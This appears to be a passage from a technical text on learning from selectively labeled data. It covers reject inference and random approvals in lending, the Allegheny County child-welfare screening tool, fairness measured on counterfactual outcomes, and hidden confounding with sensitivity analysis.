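| Bias-aware self-learning | Label a carefully chosen few | 0.817 | 221 |

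Most of the methods made little difference, but counting every refusal as a default did serious damage. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. Together with the two bad rates, this implies that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, so counting every refusal as a default mislabels the other 16% to 27%.

Kozodoi and colleagues designed the most successful method themselves. It first discards refused applicants who are very unlike accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable. It also discards those who are very similar, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants with the most extreme scores, and a more complex model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the results stop improving. The team found that labeling more people removed more of the bias but made the predictions worse, because more of the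 labels were wrong.

Compared with no reject inference, this method avoided 18 bad loans per 1,000 made. A lender that approved 30% of the 1,967 loans in the random sample would make about 590, so the difference in the actual test is only about 10 loans. The published standard errors come from averaging over repeated resamples of those same 1,967 loans, and they understate how much the results might change with a new random sample.

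Kozodoi and colleagues improved the evaluation of models much more than their training. When they tested a model on accepted applicants alone, the estimated AUC was typically wrong by 0.12. They then added refused applicants to the test data, drew a random outcome for each based on an existing model's estimate of the applicant's risk, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the error to 0.01, even though the estimates came from a biased model. They calculated that a lender could earn up to 5.7 cents more per dollar lent by using this method to choose its approval rate, and up to 2.1 cents more from the improved training.

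### A bank with too little evidence

Reject inference is harder when staff base decisions on facts missing from the records. One remedy is to look for a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but had no direct influence on the decision. In 2013, three researchers tried this on records from a German bank, which had received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and seen 169 defaults. They chose the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance.

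In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026), one of the three, reproduced the study's published results and found that time at an address hardly predicts default either. It scored 0.33 on a standard test of predictive strength, where analysts usually want at least 10. The original estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for people who would repay than for otherwise similar people who would default. Bücker's approximate 95% range for that ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, so the data provide very little information about how far the accepted applicants differed from the rest.

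Reweighting can't solve the problem, because the bank accepted 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63% of existing ones. Weights derived from the 2013 model reduce the effective sample size of the 4,000 accepted applications to 154.

Bücker also proved that a good shadow variable is unlikely to exist in such data. If a bank's score makes the best use of the recorded facts to predict default, any fact that improves the score also affects who gets a loan. The exceptions are facts whose relation to default the score can't represent. For example, a linear score can't capture a risk that is high for both small and large values of a feature.

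The result was the same in LendingClub's much larger data set for 2014, which covers about 1.8 million applications. None of the six facts that Bücker examined qualified as a shadow variable. The credit score was the strongest predictor of repayment, but it influenced approval about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

*The illusion of improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026), which Bücker cites, found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy over a retraining cycle while its recall collapses. This can happen when one outcome is rare. If 10% of applicants default, a model that never predicts a default is 90% accurate but has a recall of zero for defaults.

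### Approving some applicants at random

A lender that approves some refused applicants at random can observe whether they repay instead of guessing. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, arranged this with a South African lender that offered four-month loans at an annual interest rate of 200%. The lender refused half of new applicants, and about 20% of new borrowers defaulted. During the experiment, loan officers divided the people they had refused into clearly unsuitable and marginal cases. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal cases for the officers to approve.

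Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that these loans were profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans. Lending to some applicants just below the threshold to learn about them may therefore cost a lender nothing, at least at such a high interest rate.

However, the officers approved only 53% of the cases the computer assigned for approval, because they had financial reasons to avoid risk. This brings back the problem of selective labels, since the borrowers were no longer a random sample of marginal applicants. If the officers avoided the worst risks, a model trained on these loans would overestimate how many marginal applicants repay.

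For a later experiment in the Philippines, the same researchers built the randomness into credit-scoring software. Karlan and Zinman, in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011), describe how First Macro Bank, near Manila, used it to decide on small business loans:

| Credit score | Applicants | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31 | 166 | None |
| 31 to 45 | 1,601, together with the next row | 60% |
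| 46 to 59 | | 85% |
| Above 59 | 391 | Certain, subject to checks |

Loan officers saw only an instruction to approve or reject, and didn't know it was partly random. The software selected 1,272 of the 1,601 marginal applicants for approval, but 351 of those 1,272 never received a loan, because further checks changed the decision or the applicants withdrew. Some selection therefore remains, though less than in South Africa. The known probabilities also keep the inverse propensity weights small, at 1.7 for the lower band and 1.2 for the upper. The bank still learned nothing about people who scored below 31.

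A third of the borrowers in the experiment paid late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans. The article gives no profit figure, but we can estimate one roughly. A typical loan was $220 over 13 weeks, at an effective annual rate of more than 60%. If the bank lost the full amount of every loan it wrote off, it would lose about $16 per loan, averaged over all its loans, which is close to what it would earn on each in interest and fees. The real losses were probably smaller because borrowers repaid in weekly installments, but the bank also had to cover its running costs.

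Monedo's random sample covered all kinds of applicants, so it was the most informative of the three and probably the most expensive. For their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed a loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on each default, so a repaid loan would earn $65 and a default would lose $155. With 66% of loans defaulting, the lender would lose an average of $80 per random approval, or about $158,000 on the whole sample.

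If the random sample let Monedo set a better approval rate and earn an extra 5.7 cents per dollar, the lender would recover the sample's cost after about 7,400 further loans. Monedo could have achieved the same gain with Kozodoi and colleagues' evaluation method, which needs no random approvals, but nobody would have known that the method worked without the random sample.

### Why learning needs some randomness

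Kilbertus and colleagues showed in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2020) that a lender with a fixed threshold can keep using a bad rule forever. The lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, so it can learn that it wrongly approved someone but not that it wrongly refused someone.

Suppose that a loan earns $20 if the borrower repays and loses $30 otherwise, so the lender needs a repayment rate above 60% to make a profit. In one district, 75% of applicants would repay, but only five of the first ten borrowers do. The chance of five or fewer repaying is about 8%. The lender now estimates a rate of 50%, refuses everyone from the district and receives no more evidence. If it had instead overestimated repayment in a district where only 50% repay, it would have kept lending until the losses revealed the error. A lender with selective labels therefore tends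 to correct its overestimates of repayment but not its underestimates.

Random approvals let the lender discover both kinds of mistake. If 1,000 people from the district apply each month and the lender approves a random 5% of them, it will have 300 outcomes after six months, enough to estimate the repayment rate to within about five percentage points. If only 50% of the borrowers repay, the experiment costs $1,500. If 75% repay, the experiment makes a profit, and lending to all applicants from the district will earn $7,500 a month.

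Kilbertus and colleagues proposed that lenders directly learn a rule for approving applicants, rather than train a predictor and then apply a threshold. The rule gives each kind of applicant some probability of approval, and the method adjusts those probabilities to increase the lender's benefit while meeting a fairness condition. In their experiments, this improved both benefit and fairness compared with the two-step approach.

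Later researchers have tried to learn more from each loan. Rateike and colleagues (2022) also used the features of refused applicants, which a lender knows even without seeing their outcomes. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) designed a way to collect data by exploring groups that a classifier would otherwise keep rejecting. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) studied applicants who change their features to get approved, and found learning methods for that setting with known limits on total losses.

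### Harm to borrowers and fairness

Applicants whom a lender approves at random receive something they asked for, unlike people in a holdout, but it is less clear whether the loan helps them. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman surveyed applicants six to twelve months later. Those the computer had chosen for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, and they had higher incomes, but they reported more depression and stress. After 15 to 27 months, more of them had a credit score, and the loans had not affected the scores themselves.

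The Philippine results were less favorable. After 11 to 22 months, applicants in the approval group had fewer businesses and employees than those in the rejection group, and slightly lower well-being. But they were better able to cope with risk and could more easily borrow from friends and family. These averages may hide serious harm to the people who defaulted. None of the applicants in either country knew that chance had affected the decision.

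The Philippine design also disadvantaged the 329 applicants whom the software rejected at random, since the bank might have approved some of them under a fixed threshold. A lender can avoid these random rejections by keeping its usual threshold and approving a few randomly chosen applicants below it. To limit losses, it can offer them smaller loans, but people who repay a small loan might not repay a larger one.

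A fixed approval threshold can lock in an unfair rule. If early data led a lender to underestimate repayment in some group, the lender will keep refusing members of that group until somebody tests the estimate. Random approvals can test it, though they may seem unfair because they treat some identical applicants differently. Some kinds of reject inference make the original error worse. Suppose a bank refused 80 of 100 applicants from a minority, and 4 of the 20 it accepted defaulted. Counting every refusal as a default raises the group's recorded default rate from 20% to 84%, so the bank's past refusals increase the next model's estimate of risk for the whole group.

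### Using other lenders' records

A cheaper option is to find out what happened to refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so a bank can often look up whether someone it refused later repaid a similar loan. In 2002, Ash and Meester tested this on business leases. Their estimates of the default rate at each level of approval were considerably closer to the actual rate than estimates that ignored refused applicants.

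This approach uses refused applicants' actual repayments to other lenders. The bureau-score method that Kozodoi and colleagues tested instead guesses outcomes from a person's general credit score, and it did slightly worse than no reject inference. Repayments to other lenders are still a selective sample, though, because they exist only for people those lenders approved. Those loans may also differ from the refused ones in size, length and interest rate, which can affect whether people repay.

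Bureau records are least useful for people with few other places to borrow. In South Africa, the rejection group did not simply get loans elsewhere, and in the Philippines, bureaus had little information on small business owners. A bank could save money by using bureau records for refused applicants who later borrowed from another lender, and keeping its random approvals for the kinds of applicants who rarely can borrow elsewhere.

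## How is risk in child welfare estimated as if no investigation followed?

When someone calls a child protection hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. A risk score is most useful for this decision if it estimates what would happen without an investigation. An agency can hardly ignore reports at random to measure this, so Coston and colleagues estimated this baseline outcome from past hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

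State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Between 2010 and 2019, they opened investigations for 44% of about 80,000 such reports (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

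### Choosing an outcome to predict

The tool's developers knew that they lacked the ideal data. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, explain that they would have needed records of children whom someone reported and the county then left alone for two years. Instead, they had records of what followed each decision:

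| Within two years of a report | Someone reports the child again | The child enters foster care |
|---|---|---|
| County investigated | 45% | 13% |
| County did not investigate | 53% | 5% |

Coston and colleagues rule out foster placement as a measure of baseline risk, the risk a child faces if no investigation follows. They do so because a court removes a child only after the county has looked into the family, so even a child in great danger isn't removed without an investigation. The 5% of uninvestigated children who later entered foster care must have come to the county's attention again, so their placement depended on a later decision to act as well as on how much danger they were in.

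A second report avoids this problem because a teacher or neighbor can call again whether or not the county investigated the first time, so the outcome exists for every child. The screener's next decision can't affect this outcome, because the new call comes first. Coston and colleagues define Y⁰ as whether someone reports the child again within six months if the county does not investigate. However, this outcome counts calls rather than injuries. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, while a child whose abuse nobody notices counts as safe.

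### How the most endangered cases come to look safe

Coston and colleagues first tested their approach on the simulated data described earlier. The recorded event rate in those data is 17%, but it would be 40% if nobody received treatment and 4% if everybody did. The cases fall into two groups with the same risks without treatment. Decision-makers treat riskier cases more often, and they also treat 71% of one group but only 40% of the other.

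The recorded event rate at each level of untreated risk follows from the formulas behind the simulation:

| Untreated risk | Recorded rate, less-treated group | Recorded rate, more-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 12.6% |
| 88% | 18.3% | 10.9% |

In both groups, people with an untreated risk of 88% have fewer recorded events than people with a risk of 50%, because almost all of the higher-risk people receive treatment. A flexible model trained on these records would rank the most endangered people below those in moderate danger. It would also predict lower risk for the more-treated group, although the two groups' untreated risks are identical. Coston and colleagues found that adding the treatment to the ordinary model as a feature did not solve the problem.

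The usual evaluation can't expose the error, because it compares predictions with the same records. For people in the less-treated group whose untreated risk is 50%, a model that correctly predicts 50% appears to overestimate risk by more than 20 points, while a model that predicts 27.5% appears perfect.

### The Allegheny study

The real data covered more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 features. These features included the type of allegation, the screener's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with the courts, child protection and mental health services. Coston and colleagues trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on only the calls that the county did not investigate. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Reweighting the uninvestigated calls to resemble the whole set made no difference.

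They then compared the two models in three ways:

| Test data | Which model ranks risk better? | Which model gives accurate probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Ordinary | Ordinary; the counterfactual model seems to overestimate |
| Recorded outcomes of uninvestigated calls only | About equal | About equal |
| Doubly robust estimates of Y⁰ for all calls | Counterfactual | Counterfactual; the ordinary model underestimates |

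The test on uninvestigated calls leaves out the families the county investigated, for whom the ordinary model does worst. The two groups also differ in how much the county knows about them. A parent with a history of abuse is more likely to prompt an investigation and has a longer record, which may make the risk easier to predict.

The same distortion affects comparisons by race. Recorded outcomes made the counterfactual model's probabilities seem less accurate for one race than the other, but the doubly robust estimates showed that they were accurate for both Black and white families. Black families had been more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded rate of new reports.

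The counterfactual model does better in the doubly robust evaluation, but that evaluation partly depends on the model. It uses the model's predictions as its outcome model and corrects them with the reweighted records. If the records omit something important, the model and the evaluation can be wrong in the same direction.

Coston and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with later decisions by social workers. If the workers judge risk competently, scores should rise from families the county did not investigate, to those it investigated, to those it offered services, to those whose children it placed in foster care. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The ordinary model gave more high scores to the uninvestigated families than to any other group.

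At the time, the county investigated about half of all calls. If it had chosen the half with the highest scores from the counterfactual model, it would have investigated 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed. With the ordinary model's scores, it would have investigated only slightly more than 50% of them, about what it would achieve by choosing calls at random.

A related test asked how well each model's predictions of new reports also predicted placement among the investigated families:

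| | Ordinary model | Counterfactual model | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.48 (0.46 to 0.49) | 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) | 0.50 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve (95% interval) | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.14) | 0.18 (0.16 to 0.19) | 0.14 |

The ordinary model did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that a child in foster care is no longer at home to be reported, so the model learned to associate the signs that predict placement with a low risk of new reports. The counterfactual model avoided this mistake, but its AUC of 0.62 is modest. The county's own model, which its developers trained directly on placements, reached 0.76 on a different set of records. The test is good evidence against the ordinary model, but it doesn't show that new reports are the best outcome to predict when trying to find children who need foster care.

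### Do the three assumptions hold?

The estimates of Y⁰ depend on the same three assumptions as any reweighting of logged decisions. The simulated data satisfied these assumptions by design, but each has to be justified separately for the Allegheny County data.

*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated call is its Y⁰, whatever the county decides about other families. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable, and they gave all the children in a family the same decision so that different decisions for siblings could not violate it. However, a call recorded as uninvestigated could still have involved a home visit. Before the county adopted the tool, its staff had to visit the home before dismissing any report about a child aged six or younger. It later limited this rule mainly to children aged three or younger, although screeners could still request a visit for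 any child. For young children, then, the recorded outcomes follow a home visit without a full investigation. If the county stopped making those visits, the baseline risk could change.

Abuse reports have no *overlap*, because the law requires an investigation, and some of the other calls have very little. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) used the same kind of data from the county in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* and estimated that about 20% of calls had more than a 99% chance of being investigated. They removed those calls, but keeping them gave much the same results. Leaving these calls out does little harm, because a screener doesn't need a score when the decision is already certain. However, the model then can't be used to tell whether some of the investigations were unnecessary.

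The most doubtful assumption is that the log contains every fact that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome. No test of the log can confirm this. Coston and colleagues argue that the recorded features capture most of what screeners use, and some evidence supports this. The log includes the screeners' ratings of risk and danger, which should reflect part of what they heard on the phone. Screeners and supervisors also told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation, and the log contains both.

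There is also evidence against it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) summarizes a study by Kawakami and colleagues, who observed and interviewed the county's screeners. The screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was probably happening in the family, and their conclusions influenced whether they followed the score. A category such as "inadequate physical care" leaves out most of those details. In Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues likewise found that caseworkers justified disagreeing with a score by saying it lacked context.

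In the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to display some incorrect scores, but the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners were evidently using other information. It is unclear whether the log contains that information, because they could have found it in the county's records, which are in the log, or heard it from the caller.

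If screeners investigate the calls that sound worst, the model underestimates baseline risk, as in the earlier example where doctors saw a warning sign that was missing from the records. The problem may be worse in logs from after the tool was introduced. The county now investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, but supervisors regularly overrule this. These exceptions preserve some overlap between investigated and uninvestigated reports, but a supervisor who dismisses a high-scoring report has probably heard something reassuring that the coded data omit.

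### Equal error rates on the wrong outcome

Many researchers judge the fairness of a score by comparing its error rates across groups. *Equalized odds* requires every group to have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the event that the model flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the event that it misses). Coston and colleagues argue that these rates should be calculated using Y⁰. Otherwise, a flagged person who was protected by an intervention counts as a false positive.

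They give the example of a school that tutors pupils who are likely to fail an exam. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every tutored boy passes. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, that 40 of each would fail without help, and that 20 of those boys get a tutor. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring flags 40 boys and 40 girls. The records show 80 boys passing, including the 20 tutored boys the model had flagged, so its false positive rate for boys is 25%. The rate for girls is zero. The model looks biased against boys, although it correctly predicted how every pupil would do without a tutor.

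Mishler and colleagues show that, conversely, a model can look fair when it isn't. In their example, minority pupils need tutoring more often than other pupils and are also more likely to receive it. The model has the same error rates for both groups on recorded outcomes, flagging 80% of pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass. The table shows the result if tutoring always works.

| Per 1,000 pupils | Minority | Majority |
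|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Pass because of a tutor | 240 | 80 |
| Fail in the records | 160 | 120 |
| Recorded failures the model flags (80%) | 128 | 96 |
| Rescued pupils the model flags (10%) | 24 | 8 |
| Share of pupils needing a tutor whom the model flags | 152 / 400 = 38% | 104 / 200 = 52% |
| Share of them who had a tutor before the model | 60% | 40% |

If the school now tutors only the pupils whom the model flags, minority pupils who need help become less likely to get it, and other pupils who need help become more likely to get it. The harm depends on how well tutoring works. If tutoring prevents half of the failures that would otherwise occur, the model flags 59% of the minority pupils who need help and 66% of the majority pupils who do. If tutoring prevents none, the model flags 80% in both groups, because recorded outcomes then match baseline outcomes.

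Coston and colleagues worked out when fairness on recorded outcomes carries over to baseline outcomes. The simplest case concerns how often the event occurs in each group. Let T be 1 for people who receive the intervention. Within any group,

baseline rate = recorded rate + P(T = 1, Y⁰ = 1) − P(T = 1, Y¹ = 1).

The last two terms give the share of the group for whom the intervention prevented the event, minus the share for whom it caused one. Two groups with equal recorded rates have equal baseline rates only if this net share is also equal, which is the paper's *balance condition* in this case. The paper proves similar conditions for precision and equalized odds. For equalized odds, adding the prevented events back must change both groups' error rates by the same amount.

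The condition could hold by coincidence, but there is reason to expect it only if the groups receive the intervention equally often at the same baseline risk and have the same risk after receiving it. Child protection probably doesn't meet the first requirement. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, the county was about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterward, the gap was 6 to 7 points. Two of the three researchers built the tool. Their measure of maltreatment is placement within six months if the child stays at home, which has the weakness described earlier.

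Correcting unfairness on recorded outcomes can therefore create it on baseline outcomes. Coston and colleagues applied a standard correction to their simulated data, in which the counterfactual model was already fair to both groups. Among people who would have the event without treatment, its scores fell short of 100% by an average of 50 points in both groups. After the correction, the average shortfall was 58 points in the more-treated group and 64 in the less-treated one, so risk was now underestimated more for the people who were already less likely to get treatment.

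### Correcting a score that already exists

Mishler and colleagues designed a correction that uses baseline outcomes. It starts with any model that labels people high-risk or low-risk, including a commercial one whose workings are secret. For each combination of group and label, a computer then randomly changes some of the labels. There are two groups and two labels, so the method has to choose four probabilities. It picks the ones that minimize

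w⁺ × P(Y⁰ = 0, labeled high-risk) + w⁻ × P(Y⁰ = 1, labeled low-risk),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The choice must also keep the differences between the groups' baseline error rates below limits that the user sets. Both the cost and the differences are linear in the four probabilities, so standard software can solve the problem. The analyst estimates the unknown baseline error rates with the doubly robust formula. Once the probabilities are set, the method needs only a person's group and original label.

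The demonstration used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and data on 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The baseline decision was release within three days of arrest. The demonstration weighted both kinds of error equally and allowed a difference of up to 5 points.

| Estimated baseline error rate | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
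| False positives, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| Share of all labels that are wrong | 36% | 39% |

The correction randomly changes 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low-risk and 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high-risk. This nearly equalizes the false positive rates, but mostly by wrongly flagging more white defendants. Few courts would want to explain to a defendant that the high-risk label was assigned at random. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis only as an illustration, because the data contain just a few facts about each defendant and may not satisfy the assumptions.

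The method worked less well on the Allegheny calls. The model Mishler and colleagues trained was already close to fair, with differences between groups of about 2 points in false positives and 9 in false negatives. When they weighted a missed case more than twice as heavily as a false alarm, the correction labeled every family high-risk. When they weighted a false alarm more than 1.5 times as heavily as a missed case, it labeled every family low-risk. Giving every family the same label satisfies equalized odds perfectly but doesn't help a screener. This happens because the method uses only a family's group and its original label. Many people would consider a missed case of abuse more than twice as bad as an unnecessary investigation, so it seems better to build fairness into the model during training, as Mishler and colleagues suggest for such data.

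### What the county's tool predicts

Coston and colleagues analyzed past calls and did not change the tool. By the time they published, the county had moved away from their target. The first version of the tool combined two models, one predicting placement within two years if the county investigated and the other predicting a new report within two years if it did not. Screeners saw only the higher of the two scores. The second model's target was close to the baseline risk that Coston and colleagues estimated, but it covered two years instead of six months.

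The county dropped that model in November 2018 for several reasons, which Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) give in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. High scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations that lead to frequent calls. Racial differences are larger in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to overrepresent Black children. Screeners also found the high-scoring cases less convincing. When the developers compared the scores with hospital injury records, the model added nothing to the placement model.

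Since then, the tool has predicted placement alone. The developers had 82,211 records, each covering one child in one report, and built version 2 from the 45,801 that the county had investigated. The reports dated from April 2010 to July 2014, before the tool existed, so its scores could not have affected them. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, version 3 was still the latest in 2026. It predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.

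This is an estimate of Y¹, the outcome with an investigation, which can differ greatly from the risk without one. Consider a family in which a parent's drinking endangers a child, but a visit and a place in a treatment program would solve the problem. The child is unlikely to enter foster care after an investigation, so the score is low, even though an investigation would help this family more than most. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, does not make this distinction. It describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years" and does not mention placement or that the estimate assumes an investigation.

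The county's choice still has advantages, because a court-ordered removal is a more serious event than a phone call and high scores are associated with physical harm. In the 2019 analysis, the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). Hospital injuries might make a better target, since doctors can record them whether or not the county investigates, but the developers used them only to check the scores. They also considered predicting deaths and near-deaths, but found only 21 suitable cases in about five years.

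The Colorado score that Grimon and Mills tested also predicts foster placement, and Los Angeles County uses a similar tool. Oregon stopped using its algorithm and California abandoned a planned one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity. In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it might replace the single score with several that predict different outcomes. One of these scores could estimate the risk without an investigation, and screeners could compare it with the risk of placement if they open an investigation.

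## What if decision-makers acted on facts the log leaves out?

*Hidden confounding* is bias from facts that affected both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the log. Suppose 1,000 calls to a child protection hotline look identical in the log. In half of them, the caller sounds alarmed for good reason. The screener can hear the alarm, but the log doesn't record it.

| | Alarmed callers | Other callers | All calls |
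|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not investigated | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Of those, reported again | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Would be reported again if nobody investigated | 150 | 30 | 180 |

In the log, 10% of the uninvestigated calls led to another report, but the true baseline risk is 18%. Reweighting doesn't correct this, because calls that look identical in the log all have the same estimated propensity (60%) and get the same weight. An outcome model also gives these calls the same prediction.

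### Why more data doesn't settle it

An analyst who has only the log can write the baseline risk as

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r,

where r is the unknown share of investigated calls that would have led to another report without the investigation. If r can be anything from 0% to 100%, the baseline risk lies between 6% and 46%. If the analyst assumes that the investigated calls were between one and three times as risky as the others, r lies between 10% and 30% and the baseline risk between 10% and 18%. The truth is at the very top of that range. An analyst who had allowed for a ratio of at most two would have stopped at 14% and missed it.

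As in the fraud example, a larger log reduces only the sampling error. That error widens the range to about 4.5–49% with 1,000 calls and 5.9–46.3% with 100,000.

*Hidden Tails* shows the same limit in a simulation that estimates a model's *tail risk*, its average loss on the cases it predicts worst (here, the worst quarter). Increasing the data from 1,000 records to 100,000 cut the average width of the guaranteed range for this risk from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. The missing outcomes alone accounted for a width of 0.09 at every sample size.

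### Comparing adjusted logs with experiments

Hidden confounding can't be detected from the log alone, so the best way to measure it is to compare estimates from the log with the results of an experiment. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) did this for 663 Facebook advertising experiments, each of which had randomly withheld an advertiser's ads from a control group. The researchers set the control group aside and tried to estimate the ads' effect by comparing the remaining users who had seen an ad with those who had not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including Facebook's estimates of how likely each user was to respond.

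They measured the effect as *lift*, the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of some action among people who saw them. Their better method was *double machine learning*, a doubly robust approach that uses flexible models for both the propensity and the outcome.

| Median across experiments | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as filling a cart | Final steps, such as buying |
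|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in the experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Lift from the log, double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Lift from the log, matching on propensity | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Absolute error of double machine learning, in percentage points | 115 | 103 | 57 |

In roughly four fifths of cases, double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than an unadjusted comparison did. Gordon and colleagues blame the remaining error more on the data than on the methods, because an auction determines which ad a person sees at each moment, and advertising platforms don't usually keep the details of every auction.

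The errors look smaller when we express them in terms of the baseline outcome, which is the rate at which people would have acted without the ad. This equals their actual rate divided by one plus the lift. If we take the medians at face value, baseline estimates from the log are too low by about 30% for early steps, 25% for middle steps and 15% for purchases. Errors of that size would still matter in a risk score. Advertising may also be an unusually hard case, since platforms deliberately show ads to people likely to respond. Estimates from the logs were worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

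The evidence from lending and medicine covers far fewer cases and is harder to interpret. Monedo's random loans showed that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants misjudged its AUC by 0.12, but part of that error came from differences that were in the records. Either hidden confounding or the very large weights could explain why Sperrin and colleagues' reweighted treatment effects had the wrong sign.

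### Facts that are missing only at prediction time

Sometimes the log contains a fact that the model can't use when it makes a prediction. Hotlines record their calls, for example, but screeners' software can't analyze speech while the caller is still on the line. Race may have influenced past decisions, but an agency may not want a model to use it. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) calls this situation *runtime confounding*.

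Developers commonly leave such facts out of the training data altogether, which in the hotline example produces the wrong answer of 10%. The paper proposes training in two steps instead:

1. Train a model on the uninvestigated calls using every recorded fact, including the recordings. It learns that the risk is 30% when the caller sounds alarmed and 6% otherwise.
2. Apply that model to all 1,000 calls, then train a second model to predict the results from only the facts that will be available to screeners. Because half the callers sound alarmed, it learns the average of 30% and 6%, which is the correct 18%.

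A doubly robust version uses the weighted records to correct the first model's estimates before the second step. Coston and colleagues tested both versions on more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County. They predicted whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated, and treated race and the allegations as unavailable at prediction time. The mean squared error was 0.290 with the usual practice, 0.249 with the two-step method and 0.248 with the doubly robust version.

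The usual practice sometimes did best in simulations where the unavailable facts mattered little, because it has less to estimate. The method's larger limitation is that it only helps with facts somebody recorded. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the method to prediction intervals, with the same limitation.

### How different could the unseen cases be?

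When nobody recorded the missing facts, an analyst can state how much they might matter and calculate what follows. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much riskier the unseen cases can be than observed cases with the same recorded features. If Γ is the largest ratio the analyst allows, the highest possible risk for a kind of case is

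observed risk × (1 + share of cases unseen × (Γ − 1)).

They applied this to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Applicants' own choices are a source of hidden confounding, because someone who turns down the bank's offer may have had a better one elsewhere, which the bank's records don't show.

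The formula can change the order in which a lender ranks applicants. Suppose that Γ is 2:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among similar people who got a loan | 2% | 3% |
| Share of similar people who did not get one | 90% | 20% |
| Highest possible default rate | 3.8% | 3.6% |

An ordinary score favors A, but a cautious lender might prefer B because the bank has seen how most people like B repay. Rambachan and colleagues found that if the bank lent to the safest third of applicants, switching from an ordinary score to a cautious one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

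The same approach gives a range for a model's accuracy. The ordinary score had an AUC of 0.637 if there was no hidden confounding. If people without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar people with loans, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

An analyst can report how large Γ must be to overturn a conclusion instead of choosing one value. The score's squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The true gap could be zero only if people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people with loans. At Monedo, refused applicants were about twice as likely to default as accepted ones, but the recorded facts probably explain part of that difference. A ratio of 1.69 among people with identical records is therefore large, though not impossible.

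Other data can help set the limits. Suppose a bank can see whether refused applicants defaulted on a credit card, and the card record matches the loan outcome for 90% of its own borrowers. If the same is true of refused applicants, and 5% of them defaulted on a card, then between 5% and 15% would have defaulted on the loan. The assumption could fail if being refused a loan caused people to fall behind on their cards.

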